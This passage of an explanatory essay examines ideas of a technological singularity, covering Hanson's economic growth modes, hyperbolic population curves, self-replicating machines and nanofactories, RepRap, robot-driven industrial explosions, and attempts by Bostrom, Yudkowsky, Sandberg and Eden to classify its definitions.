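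Hanson thinks machines that could do most human work are the most likely cause of such a jump. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and factories could produce machine workers much faster than parents and schools can produce human ones. The machines would only have to match people, so in his view the next singularity doesn't require a superhuman mind, just as farming and industry didn't.

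### How good is the extrapolation?

The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks depends on the choice of model. Hanson's simple sum of exponentials fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but with it the next doubling time could be anywhere from about three weeks to four years. It also needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which splits one big jump into two smaller ones.

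Hanson checked his models by fitting them to data from before 1900 and comparing their predictions with growth in the twentieth century. Output grew 37-fold over the century. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, and his preferred model predicted only 22-fold. This tested whether the models could follow a mode that was already under way, and predicting a new mode is much harder. Someone who applied Hanson's method in 1700 would have known of one jump in the growth rate, of about 250-fold, and would have forecast a next doubling time of about 3.6 years. The foraging economy had doubled about nine times, so they would have expected the farming economy to do the same. At 900 years per doubling, starting when farming became dominant around 4900 BC, the next jump would have come at about AD 3200. The forecast growth would have been two to four times too fast and about 1,400 years late.

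Growth since 2000 has also been slower than the preferred model predicted. Its fitted parameters imply that the doubling time should have been falling from about 14 years towards 6.3, and that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. According to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), output only doubled.

Hanson has been fairly cautious about the forecast. In another version of the paper's abstract, he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he called the opening of the magazine article a bit too bold. The published text says he expects another break of this kind, whereas his last draft said that one "may" come.

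### One accelerating curve

Other researchers describe growth as a single curve that has been getting steeper all along. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted such a curve to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. Their formula was N = 179 billion / τ^0.99, where τ is the number of years left until Friday, 13 November 2026, when the population in the formula becomes infinite. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population roughly doubles whenever the remaining time halves.

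| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | about 8.3 |

The formula held up until the 1990s, about thirty years after publication, although population growth had peaked in the 1960s and the birth rate has since roughly halved (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). The last actual figure in the table comes from DeGeurin (2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). Von Foerster may never have believed in the date. Rocha (2026, *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*) reads the paper as tongue-in-cheek and thinks von Foerster expected social or biological limits to hold the population down.

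A model by the economist Michael Kremer, described in Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives a plausible reason why the pattern lasted so long. In the model, larger populations produce more inventions, and better technology feeds more people. If the population always expands to the limit that technology can feed, its growth rate rises in proportion to its size, which is enough for a finite-time singularity. Populations stopped expanding to that limit when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. More food and better technology then made people richer instead of more numerous.

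Although the slowdown in population growth was well known by 2001, Johansen and Sornette (2001) argued for a finite-time singularity in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They fitted curves to population, world output and stock market indices. A simple curve for population became infinite in 2078. When they added oscillations that speed up as the critical date approaches, the best fit gave 2056, and repeating the fit with slightly different data gave a range of 2052 ± 10. In their view, a singularity in the equations marks an abrupt change of regime rather than an infinite population, because friction always keeps the real quantity finite, as it does when a spinning coin settles on a table. Population growth peaked in 1970, about 80 years before their critical date. They pointed out that this gap is only 4% of the period they studied, and took the slowdown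 as a sign that the transition had begun. If acceleration and deceleration both support the theory, it is hard to think of population figures that would count against it.

Roodman's version, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, allows for random shocks such as epidemics. In his preferred fit to world output since 10,000 BC, the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles. In this model, the median year for infinite output is 2047, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability describes only the equation's behavior, and Roodman acknowledges that infinite output would violate the laws of physics. He concludes that output might grow enormously or collapse, and that the world economy is probably less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

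The dates from such curves vary a lot with the period a researcher chooses. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolates accelerating growth from several historical periods. The extrapolation from AD 1 to 500 reaches infinity somewhere between 1700 and 2000, the one from 500 to 1000 reaches it in about 2100, and the one from 1300 to 1950 reaches it in the late twentieth century.

Roodman notes that an endless series of Hanson's modes would also reach a singularity. If farming lasted 7,000 years and each later mode lasted a hundredth as long as the one before, the next three would last 70 years, then about eight months, then about two and a half days. An infinite number of them would take less than 71 years in total. Hanson extrapolates only one more mode, because he expects growth to run into physical limits.

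Hanson and Roodman disagree about whether the past contains any breaks. In Hanson's model, farming and industry each started a new era. On Roodman's graph, they appear only as "gentle undulations" around one line, so someone who accepts that line has no reason to call either a singularity.

The data are too poor to settle this. Hanson reports that the best single curve has an average error of 10%, far worse than his own models, and that it became infinite in 2004. But each of his models has eight adjustable numbers, while such a curve has only two or three, so his should fit better. He also has just two data points from before 10,000 BC. Roodman warns that estimates of how many people lived, and how well, soon become uncertain as we look back. Johansen and Sornette add that demographers use statistical models to produce the population figures for past centuries, so some of the smoothness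 in the record may come from those models. And since De Long derived early output from population, the two series don't confirm each other. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* accepts that the record could reflect either continuous acceleration or a new growth mode, but treats it as undisputed that growth since the Industrial Revolution has been far faster than anything before.

### Could anyone have seen them coming?

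Roodman writes that people hardly foresaw either the agricultural or the industrial revolution. Foragers left no record of their expectations, but we can safely assume that nobody in 10,000 BC could have described a city. A singularity by the unpredictability definition also requires a large, sudden drop in what the best-informed people could foresee. Failing to foresee cities doesn't show such a drop, because people can rarely describe the world thousands of years ahead.

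Farming doesn't seem to have caused a singularity. The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the foraging economy, but still only 2.3% per thirty-year generation. An early farmer who expected her grandchildren to live much as she did would usually have been right, unless drought, disease or war intervened. The first cities appeared several thousand years after the first fields. The change must have been more abrupt for some foragers, who could have lost their whole way of life within a few decades as farmers filled their valley. But that break was local, and the farmers probably expected it.

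Someone in England in 1700 could have imagined a railway more easily than a forager could have imagined a city. Coal owners already used horses to pull wagons along wooden rails, and Thomas Savery had patented a steam-powered pump in 1698. A very imaginative person might have combined the two. Engines light enough to move themselves, iron cheap enough for thousands of miles of track, and the effects of railways on towns and armies would have been much harder to foresee, because they depended on knowledge nobody had yet. After the first public railway with steam locomotives opened in 1825, more railways were easy to predict.

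The Industrial Revolution probably did shorten people's prediction horizon, but gradually. A peasant in 1300 could predict much more about how his great-grandchildren would earn a living than an office worker can today. By Hanson's figures, the time world output took to double fell from about a century in 1750 to about 15 years by the late twentieth century, so several generations had time to revise their expectations. In the terms of Hanson's debate with Vinge, this was a thickening fog, where prediction gets steadily harder, rather than a wall that blocks it entirely.

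Hanson describes both transitions as sudden because each took much less time than the previous economy needed to double. The change to farming took a few thousand years, compared with 250,000, and the change to industry took a few centuries, compared with 900 years. His preferred model gives similar lengths, with the new mode's weight in overall growth rising from 10% to 90% over about 2,400 years for farming and about 430 years for industry. Both changes look short on a graph of two million years, but they were slow compared with a human lifetime, which is the better yardstick for foresight because people are the ones trying to foresee the change.

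There may also have been early signs. If Hanson's model is right, a new mode of growth exists on a small scale long before it dominates. Farming populations grew for several thousand years before they made up most of the world economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the whole economy was growing far more slowly. Someone who counted journals in 1800 and guessed that the economy would one day grow as fast would have made a very good forecast. But as Hanson says, fast-growing activities almost always slow down once the size of the economy limits them, so it would have been very hard to pick out the exception at the time.

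If the economy doubled every two weeks in Hanson's next growth mode, it would grow about 67-million-fold in a year, and nobody could revise a forecast quickly enough to keep up. That mode could well meet the unpredictability test that farming and industry fail, even if no mind involved was cleverer than a human's. Hanson himself doesn't think forecasting would become impossible, and he uses ordinary economics to predict that wages would fall below what a human needs to live on, while people who owned land or shares in the machines would become very rich.

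### Vinge's closest analogy

Vinge tentatively prefers the rise of humankind to farming, fire or printing as an analogy for the singularity, which fits his definition. A forager's baby adopted by a Roman family would have grown up as a Roman, because farming and cities changed how people lived without changing what they were able to understand. A chimpanzee adopted by the same family would never have been able to follow a lawsuit. So by Vinge's standard, farming and industry were not singularities, however much they changed people's lives. The distinction does not depend on speed, because the rise of humankind took far longer than the Industrial Revolution.

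Hanson's figures give some reason to doubt that a new kind of mind matters so much for growth. He includes an earlier growth mode, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. The human foraging economy doubled about 150 times as fast. In his preferred model, farming then sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 145-fold. If these jumps are comparable, farming and industry each sped up growth about as much as the arrival of human minds did, though they only changed how people of ordinary intelligence made their living. Hanson admits that brain size isn't obviously a measure of output, so the first jump may not belong in the series.

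Calling farming and industry "singularities" adds very little to calling them "economic revolutions". Hanson needs a term for a jump in the growth rate that might happen again, but "a new growth mode" describes that more precisely and doesn't suggest that anything became infinite or that the future suddenly became unpredictable. "Singularity" would be justified if a change in production came too fast for the people living through it to adjust their expectations, but neither farming nor industry came that fast for most of the people who adopted it.

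## Could a new way of making things cause a singularity?

Farming and industry spread slowly enough for most people to adjust their expectations. But a production method that spread around the world within months would be a singularity by the unpredictability definition if it suddenly made forecasts of trade, war and government worthless. This would be true even if everyone involved had an ordinary human mind.

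A break of this kind has no standard name. "Lower-order singularity" is a fair description, because a new technology would cause the break without the new kind of mind that Vinge required. In most of the production methods proposed for this role, the equipment that makes products could also make more equipment.

### Equipment that makes more of itself

Suppose a one-kilogram machine can make its own weight in products every day, including copies of itself. If all the machines do nothing but copy themselves, their total mass doubles daily.

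| Day | Total mass | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 kg | a bag of sugar |
| 10 | 1 tonne | a small car |
| 20 | 1,050 tonnes | a freight train |
| 30 | 1.07 million tonnes | three Empire State Buildings |
| 41 | 2.2 billion tonnes | more than the world's yearly output of steel |
| 83 | 10²² tonnes | more than the Earth |

The last row shows that the doubling has to stop eventually. As with the lily pads in Kurzweil's story, the growth becomes noticeable very late. On day 9, three weeks before the machines reach a million tonnes, they weigh about half a tonne in total.

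Owners would presumably want some products other than more machines, which would slow the growth a great deal. If half of each day's output goes into copies, the machines weigh 192 tonnes after 30 days instead of a million tonnes. If only a tenth goes into copies, they weigh 17 kilograms.

Industry as a whole already copies itself. Steelworks supply the makers of machine tools, whose products help build new steelworks. But that takes thousands of firms and many years, whereas a self-copying machine would do it alone in days.

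### What would slow the doubling

The machines would run short of energy early. If each kilogram of machine took about 20 megajoules to make, as a kilogram of steel does, the machines would draw about 120 gigawatts on day 30, the output of 120 large power stations. On day 35, they would need more electricity than the whole world generates. By day 50, they would give off about as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

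The machines could make their own power supply, but that takes time too. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy that went into making them. An industry that ran entirely on its own panels could therefore double in size no faster than about once every eight months, however quickly its factories worked.

A single part that the machines can't make would also limit their growth, even if they could make 99% of their own parts. Suppose each machine needs a computer chip from an outside supplier who can make 83,000 a month, or about a million a year. If the machines double monthly, starting from one, the supplier keeps up for 17 months, by which time there are 131,000 machines. After that, only 83,000 machines can be added each month. A year later there are 1.1 million machines, whereas continued doubling would have produced 537 million.

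Demand might also run out, since few people would want a thousand tonnes of factory. Governments in an arms race are an exception, because each may want more than its rival has.

### Drexler's assemblers

The best-known proposal for self-copying machinery comes from Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces his description of an assembler, a device smaller than a living cell that builds things from individual atoms or small groups of them. It looks like a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A tape of bumpy molecules controls the arm's movements, like punched paper tape. Conveyors bring molecules to the arm, which moves them into place, and chemical reactions bond them to the growing structure.

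Drexler estimated that a complete replicator, with several arms, a tape reader and a small computer, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms. To be safe, he assumed a billion. Handling a million atoms a second, roughly the rate at which a fast enzyme processes molecules, it would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. The population would double 36 times in ten hours, so one replicator in a bottle of chemicals would become 2³⁶, or more than 68 billion.

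Those 68 billion replicators would weigh about a milligram. If the bottle held a kilogram of usable chemicals, they would use them up five and a half hours later and stop replicating. Drexler wrote that they would weigh a ton in less than a day, which would require at least a ton of chemicals. He did say that replicators would need materials, energy and instructions.

Drexler also warned in 1986 that replicators loose in the environment might turn the living world into dust within days, a danger later known as "grey goo". He and Chris Phoenix, another writer on nanotechnology, argued in 2004 that this kind of manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes their argument that the machinery could sit inside a nanofactory, which couldn't move about, feed on natural resources or mutate. In the version Drexler described for GiveWell's *Risks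 from atomically precise manufacturing*, a nanofactory might fit on a desk. It would work much like a 3D printer, turning common elements such as carbon and oxygen into whatever object a data file specified.

A nanofactory could still make more nanofactories. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix says that one able to copy itself in a day could yield a billion in a month, by the same arithmetic as in the table above. According to a Lifeboat Foundation post, a nation with 200 million nanofactories could in theory make 2.3 billion tonnes of products a year, but the first models would probably need so much power and such pure raw materials that explosive growth would come later.

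Nobody had demonstrated a nanofactory by the end of 2026. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) said that the technology did not exist and might not be feasible. Hanson is more positive about the engineering. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that little in Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong, although he criticizes Drexler for going well beyond physical science in later books. Both assessments could be right, because a design can obey the laws of physics and still be impossible to build with present tools.

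Forecasts of when molecular manufacturing will arrive have not done well so far. The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) quotes Phoenix as having "very little doubt" that it would arrive within three decades, and he thought it might take only ten years. It had not arrived by 2013, and the three decades end in 2033. A lack of money may be one reason for the slow progress. In 2014 Phoenix estimated that about $1 million a year was being spent on this kind of work, not counting any secret projects. He said that working on it had hurt researchers' careers since the mid-1990s, partly because many scientists doubted that it was possible and partly because leaders of the wider nanotechnology industry feared that talk of its dangers would cost them funding.

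### Trade, war and government

Phoenix and Mike Treder ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a think tank that studied what nanofactories would do to society. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Treder (2005) argued that the threat of mutual nuclear destruction and nations' dependence on one another's trade had prevented a third world war. He thought nanofactories would weaken both.

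A country that could make everything it needed from local materials and cheap solar energy would have less reason to stay on good terms with its suppliers. It could also design, test and stockpile weapons cheaply. Nuclear weapons take a large industrial effort that other countries can track, but a nanofactory that makes refrigerators could make weapons overnight. Governments would have little idea how strong their neighbours were or would soon be, which might make some cautious and tempt others to strike first. Treder also foresaw coups and civil wars, because rival groups within a country could arm themselves the same way.

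The economic effects would begin with whole industries losing their customers. Treder asked what would happen to the steel industry, then worth over $700 billion, if people could make stronger materials wherever they needed them. He expected that households could make electronics for about a dollar a pound, the cost of the raw materials. China, which relied on more than $40 billion a year of foreign investment, might face violent unrest when foreigners stopped buying its goods.

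Several of these are ordinary, fairly confident forecasts. Anyone could predict that steelmakers would suffer if nanofactories arrived. The claim about trade and peace is doubtful, since Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other until they went to war in 1914.

The argument about weapons does more to support a loss of predictability. If two countries have identical factories that double daily, and one starts a week before the other, after that week it has 128 times as many factories as its rival. If weapons output doubled every three years instead, a week's head start would give a lead of less than half a per cent. To forecast the balance of power with daily doubling, an analyst would have to know within a day or two when each side began. The lead would matter only until both countries reached the same limits on energy and materials, but a government that expected to lose its lead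 would have a reason to use it.

Phoenix thought attack would be much easier than defence. One of his examples was a mosquito-like machine that delivers a deadly substance. He expected weapons to become so varied and change so quickly that governments could no longer rely on the calculations behind nuclear deterrence. But he saw grounds for hope in biotechnology, where many dangerous uses were possible but nobody had pursued them.

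How sudden the change would be depends on who builds the first nanofactory. Phoenix described two routes. A government might run a secret programme, which could take as few as ten years and give outsiders no warning. Alternatively, hobbyists and academics might develop the technology openly and bit by bit, which would give society time to adjust. The government route could produce the wall that Vinge described, with the prediction horizon closing in quickly, while the open route would be more like Hanson's fog. Phoenix once thought the government route was safer, but he had changed his mind by 2014.

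Treder and Phoenix, in *Small Machines, Big Choices*, likewise call the time it takes to reach "exponential distribution" a major variable in assessing the risks, but they didn't know how long that would be. The dangers they list include global war and oppressive world government. If the same technology could plausibly lead to either, the political outcome would be hard to foresee.

### Printers that print printers

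People have already tried self-copying production on a small scale. In 2005 Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath started RepRap, a project to build a 3D printer that could print its own plastic parts. Bowyer (2006), in *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper*, presented it as a version of von Neumann's universal constructor, a general-purpose manufacturing machine that can also reproduce itself. According to the RepRap website, the main aim is to give away a useful machine whose owner can cheaply make another one for someone else. Its contributors hoped for large social effects, and the project's *Philosophy* page lists essays on what the printers might do to Chinese industry and how they could end intellectual property.

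The printer could make about 70% of its own parts. The 2009 Bath thesis *Towards a self-manufacturing rapid prototyping machine* predicts that the printer will not be able to make motors, cables, heating elements and some electronic components until the far future. It treats a machine that makes 94% of its own parts as an "assisted" self-replicator, with people supplying the rest and assembling the machine.

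The printers multiplied quickly at first. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) estimated in *RepRap* that there were about 4,500 after two and a half years. Starting from one machine, their number would have had to double every two and a half months to reach that total. If that rate had continued, there would have been a printer for every person on Earth by about 2015.

Szabo, who had compared the stock market to a rolling singularity, argued on his blog Unenumerated in 2007 that the growth of self-copying printers such as RepRap would not continue. Copying a printer was slow and took a lot of manual work, and a general-purpose printer could use only materials that are easy to print at room temperature. A specialized machine could make any particular part much faster and better. Even the cheap screws and chips that RepRap's designers planned to buy depended on a huge industrial system. Szabo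 thought self-copying printers might be very useful where that system was missing, such as in space or after a nuclear war.

One of his readers went further, arguing that if home printers turned out to be useful, factories would make them better and more cheaply than other home printers could. Anyone with the chips, motors and tools to build a second printer, the reader added, could surely buy one. Another reader answered that owners could improve the design with each copy, which mass production doesn't allow.

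The free designs did spread, but companies made the printers, as the first reader predicted. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), an article by an early RepRap builder, reports that only a tiny fraction of owners print other printers, and that a mass-produced model based on RepRap costs much less than a home-made copy.

RepRap's history doesn't rule out rapid growth from self-copying equipment, because a specialized factory that makes printers can expand as fast as its suppliers and customers allow. It is stronger evidence against Treder's scenario, in which every country, or even every group of rebels, can supply itself. If large specialized plants were better at making nanofactories than nanofactories themselves were, governments could watch and license those plants, and forecasters would have fewer decision-makers to study. Szabo's objection might not apply to Drexler's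 design if one desktop machine could make almost anything as well as a specialized machine could. But Anissimov and Mijic, in *Building the Everything Machine*, suggest that the earliest nanofactories might work with only a couple of elements, such as carbon and hydrogen. The owner of such a machine would still have to buy anything that contained copper or silicon.

### Robots that build robots

A more recent proposal, which writers call an industrial explosion, needs no new chemistry. If AI could do the thinking in factories, mines and building sites, and robots could do the physical work, industry could expand without waiting for more people.

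AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about once a year, whereas today's economy takes decades. At that rate, output would grow about 16-fold in four years. The estimate is based on the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. These tables can be used to calculate how much steel, machinery and electricity it takes to produce more of the same goods.

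Davidson and MacAskill consider faster growth in *When will AI transform the physical world*, a podcast from the research group Forethought. They discuss the case for weekly doublings and the limits that natural resources would set. They divide the explosion into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots and automated factories copy themselves without human labour. Production with atomic precision, which Drexler proposed, comes only in the third.

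Weekly doublings could not last long on this planet. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs sunlight at about 120,000 terawatts. If energy use grew in step with output and came from the Sun, output could double twelve or thirteen times before industry used all of that sunlight. That would take about three months at one doubling a week, or about twelve years at one a year. Either pace would change the world enormously, but people could see the limit coming and plan around it.

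Robot production is still growing far more slowly than this. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, output doubles about every three years on average, though the rate varies widely between types of robot. Most components would not limit faster growth. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a gearbox that converts a motor's fast spin into slower, stronger movement at a joint. The supply of reducers limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise this limit as demand grows, but output can't rise much above its present trend until new factories open.

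The reducers play the same role as the chips in the earlier example. People also still do much of the work of making robots, so current growth is ordinary industrial growth rather than self-copying. It would become an industrial explosion only once robots and AI could build and run new robot factories, including the ones that make reducers.

If the AI in those factories were no more capable than the human workers it replaced, the result would be a lower-order singularity, provided the change came too fast for forecasters to predict. If the AI were superhuman, Vinge too would call the result a singularity, but because of the AI rather than the factories.

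### Riches without a singularity

Vinge thought that without superhuman minds, technology would bring only a glut of riches, "never properly absorbed". In support, he cited *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress*, a 1969 book by the molecular biologist Gunther Stent. Vinge describes a future much like Stent's, in which nobody manages to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, and computers become very powerful and then stop improving. People would probably see it as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Vinge notes that Stent himself said the development of transhuman intelligence was one thing that would upset his forecast.

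In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) illustrates what he meant by riches that nobody absorbs with "Edelson's Law", which holds that the number of important insights people are *not* making grows exponentially. He blames this on merely human minds failing to keep up with technology. If progress slowed, people might have thousands of years to catch up. In the meantime, they would own many things, such as huge databases, that they didn't know how to use well.

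This is a reasonable account of why abundance might not lead to endless further progress, but abundance could still be unpredictable. A society can fail to absorb new riches by wasting them or fighting over them. In his talk, Vinge lists several questions that nobody can answer, including how close technology is to "giving irritable individuals the power to kill us all". If someone used that power, he would class the result as a catastrophe rather than a singularity, but it would make forecasts just as unreliable.

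Bostrom gave a more specific argument at Hanson's 1998 symposium. He expected nanotechnology without superintelligence to bring very fast progress by the standards of the time, but he didn't think it would cause a singularity, because designing complex machines and medical instruments would be a huge task. He thought it would probably take several years before most things were made with nanotechnology.

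Design can become the bottleneck when manufacturing gets faster. Suppose engineers go through ten versions of a new engine. For each one, they spend a week on the design, wait four weeks for the parts and spend a week testing, so the project takes 60 weeks. If a nanofactory delivers the parts overnight, the project takes about 21 weeks, which is nearly three times as fast. A nanofactory a thousand times faster would hardly help further, because the engineers would still need 20 weeks to design and test.

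Phoenix's account of the secret government programme suggests that "design-ahead", as he calls it, could be one way round the bottleneck. Engineers could prepare designs for years before the first nanofactory worked, and start making products the day it did. They would still have to test the real objects, and many designs would presumably fail. But a government that wanted the products for use against an enemy would not need many of the designs to work.

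Copying also requires no new designs. A nanofactory that could make only existing rifles, drones and solar panels, but in any quantity and almost for free, could upset trade, war and government before anyone invented anything else. Bostrom's argument shows that new kinds of product would arrive over years rather than days, but it gives much less reason to think that the effects of unlimited numbers of existing products would be slow or foreseeable.

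His "several years" is also much shorter than the centuries that industry took to spread. He seems to have reserved the word "singularity" for nearly vertical progress. But a change in how people make most things, completed within a few years, might well qualify if the test is how far and how quickly the ability to predict the future declines.

Cheap production could also lead to superhuman minds. Bostrom thought that whichever came first, nanotechnology or superhuman intelligence, would fairly soon produce the other. Nanotechnology should make it easy to build computers more powerful than the human brain. He guessed that with enough hardware, researchers might create intelligent software in as little as a few years, using methods such as neural networks. If that proved too hard, they might copy outstanding human brains into computers and run them faster. A lower-order singularity would then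 be a stage on the way to Vinge's kind, and people living through it might not know where one ended and the other began.

Molecular manufacturing could instead come after smarter minds or advanced AI, and several writers expect it to. Anissimov and Mijic think the most direct route to nanofactories may be through minds smarter than ours. In Vinge's 2007 scenario without a singularity, general-purpose assemblers never arrive, because building them would depend on something like AI. Davidson and MacAskill also expect atomically precise production to come after AI has transformed industry. If these writers are right, molecular manufacturing will probably never cause a lower-order singularity, because superhuman minds may already exist by the time anyone can build a nanofactory. Robots that build robots are then the better candidate, because they might need only AI that matches people at ordinary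 work.

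## Where do the definitions disagree?

Robots that build robots might transform industry within a few years without any superhuman mind. Hanson, who defines a singularity as a sharp departure from earlier trends, could call that a singularity, but Vinge would not. Because of disagreements like this, several writers have tried to classify the definitions.

### Three claims under one name

Bostrom made the simplest division in his contribution to the 1998 symposium, where he found three distinct ideas in what people wrote about the singularity. Verticality is technological progress so fast that its graph looks almost vertical. Superintelligence is the creation of superhuman minds. Unpredictability means that we know little about what comes afterwards and have no way to find out.

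Vertical progress, superintelligence and unpredictability could each occur without the others, so there are seven combinations that someone might call a singularity. Bostrom noticed that Vinge seemed to expect all three but had not said whether all three belonged to the definition. If progress became vertical and superintelligence arrived, but people could still predict the future, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or whether there had been one and Vinge had misjudged its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people didn't talk past each other.

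In his reply, Vinge described verticality as just a plausible side effect of superintelligence, so it isn't part of his definition. He was less clear about whether unpredictability is. He claimed that superhuman minds may come soon and that progress would then be less understandable, which could be a definition with two conditions or a definition followed by a prediction.

A year before the symposium, in a mailing list message titled *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) objected to defining the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. By that definition, no singularity would occur for him if he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, even if change accelerated immensely and computing power exploded. He preferred to keep "singularity" for the acceleration and to call the limit of prediction "the horizon".

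### Three schools and their strong claims

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky sorted arguments about the singularity, rather than definitions of it, into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so we should expect more of it than our past suggests | Change follows smooth curves, so we can forecast fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil |
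| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than new gadgets alone could | Only an equally smart mind could predict what they will do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can create still smarter minds | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges far past the human level | Good, Yudkowsky |

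The core claims support one another, since technology that feeds on itself could lead to smarter minds, which could improve themselves and make the future very strange. But the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong event-horizon claim implies that nobody can make such predictions, while the strong intelligence-explosion claim implies that the predictions will be far too low.

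Suppose computing power doubles every year while human engineers do the research, and then minds that think a thousand times faster take over in 2045. If their research speeds up by the same factor, each doubling takes less than nine hours. The 54 doublings that would take until 2099 on a smooth curve would instead take about twenty days. Factories and experiments would slow these minds down, but the delays would be very unlikely to cancel the faster thinking exactly. Kurzweil could reply that better tools have always helped produce the trend, although no past tool replaced the researchers.

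Kurzweil is confident about how much computing power civilization will have in 2099, 94 years ahead, but much less confident about what it will think. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, he asks how people whose brains perform at most 10¹⁹ calculations per second could imagine what a civilization with 10⁶⁰ will be capable of thinking in 2099.

Those two attitudes are compatible, since one concerns a quantity and the other what minds will do with it. But smooth, forecastable curves are hard to combine with an unpredictability definition. If the curves still describe the things people care about after 2045, foresight has not collapsed, so by that definition there has been no singularity. If foresight has collapsed, nobody has good grounds for trusting the curves beyond 2045. A forecaster can, without contradiction, use a curve to estimate *when* foresight will fail, as Vinge did when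 he used hardware trends to arrive at 2005 to 2030.

Yudkowsky's labels fit the authors only roughly. He adapted "event horizon" from Vinge's idea but used it for the claim that the future is absolutely unpredictable, a stronger claim than Vinge was defending by 1998. A reader of the *FAI FAQ draft*, an introduction to AI risk that used the three schools, pointed out that Kurzweil's version is a hybrid. AI is a major part of it, and some of his remarks about prediction are close to Vinge's.

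Yudkowsky wanted each school of thought about the singularity to have premises and a conclusion, and he thought most other definitions lacked them. The Extropians, for example, had once defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. He asked why that moment would be interesting, apart from being defined as the singularity.

### Nine meanings or a common core?

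Sandberg included that definition in a longer list, which he compiled in 2010 from the existing literature:

- accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster
- self-improving technology, in which better technology speeds up the development of still better technology
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon
- a phase transition to a new form of organization, such as a world of posthumans
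- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection brings larger rewards but also more instability, until there is a crisis
- an inflexion point, at which growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down
- infinite progress within a finite time, which few people, if any, consider plausible

Some of these definitions are close to opposites. Sandberg models the inflexion point with the equation dX/dt = r(K − X)X, where X is what people know, K is everything there is to know and r sets the speed. Knowledge grows fastest when X is half of K, so the singularity would be the moment when people had learned half of everything there is to know, and progress would slow after that. If the singularity is instead defined as infinite progress, progress would never slow.

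Sandberg adds that a singularity could be local or global, and that it could unfold on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. Combining the nine meanings with these two scopes and four timescales gives 72 possible definitions. He thinks the major groups are accelerating change, the prediction horizon and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. These groups are much the same as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's.

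Yudkowsky's scheme excludes empowered humans, because in it the future becomes unpredictable only when smarter minds arrive. Sandberg's list can include them, because he allows that either superhuman intelligence or rapid change alone could create a prediction horizon. His complexity disaster doesn't require a superhuman mind either.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded from several years of conferences and a book of essays that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features. The first is superintelligence, meaning minds so far beyond ours that an IQ score would be meaningless. The second is acceleration in some quantity, such as computing per dollar or economic output. The third is a discontinuity, or turning point in human history.

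The formula fits Vinge and Kurzweil fairly well but not Hanson, whose 2008 article Eden cites. Hanson's next growth mode requires machines to match people, not surpass them. An earlier version of the formula would have included him. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) describes that version as requiring only a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity and a resulting discontinuity. Eden explains that he and his colleagues did not list superintelligence in the earlier version because they took it to be implied.

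Authors who accept the same three words may still disagree about what they mean. Eden explains "discontinuity" both as a turning point and as a horizon beyond which we can't foresee events. Kurzweil agrees about the turning point but thinks we can see a good deal beyond it. Thorstad points out that "acceleration" is ambiguous too. If a quantity doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4, its growth accelerates in absolute terms, because it grows by a larger amount each year, but not in relative terms, because it always grows by 100%.

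The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. He argues that on a cosmic scale the arrival of superintelligence would be no more important than earlier increases in complexity. Eden treats this as a powerful argument against the singularity, although Chaisson seems to expect a singularity as Vinge defines it.

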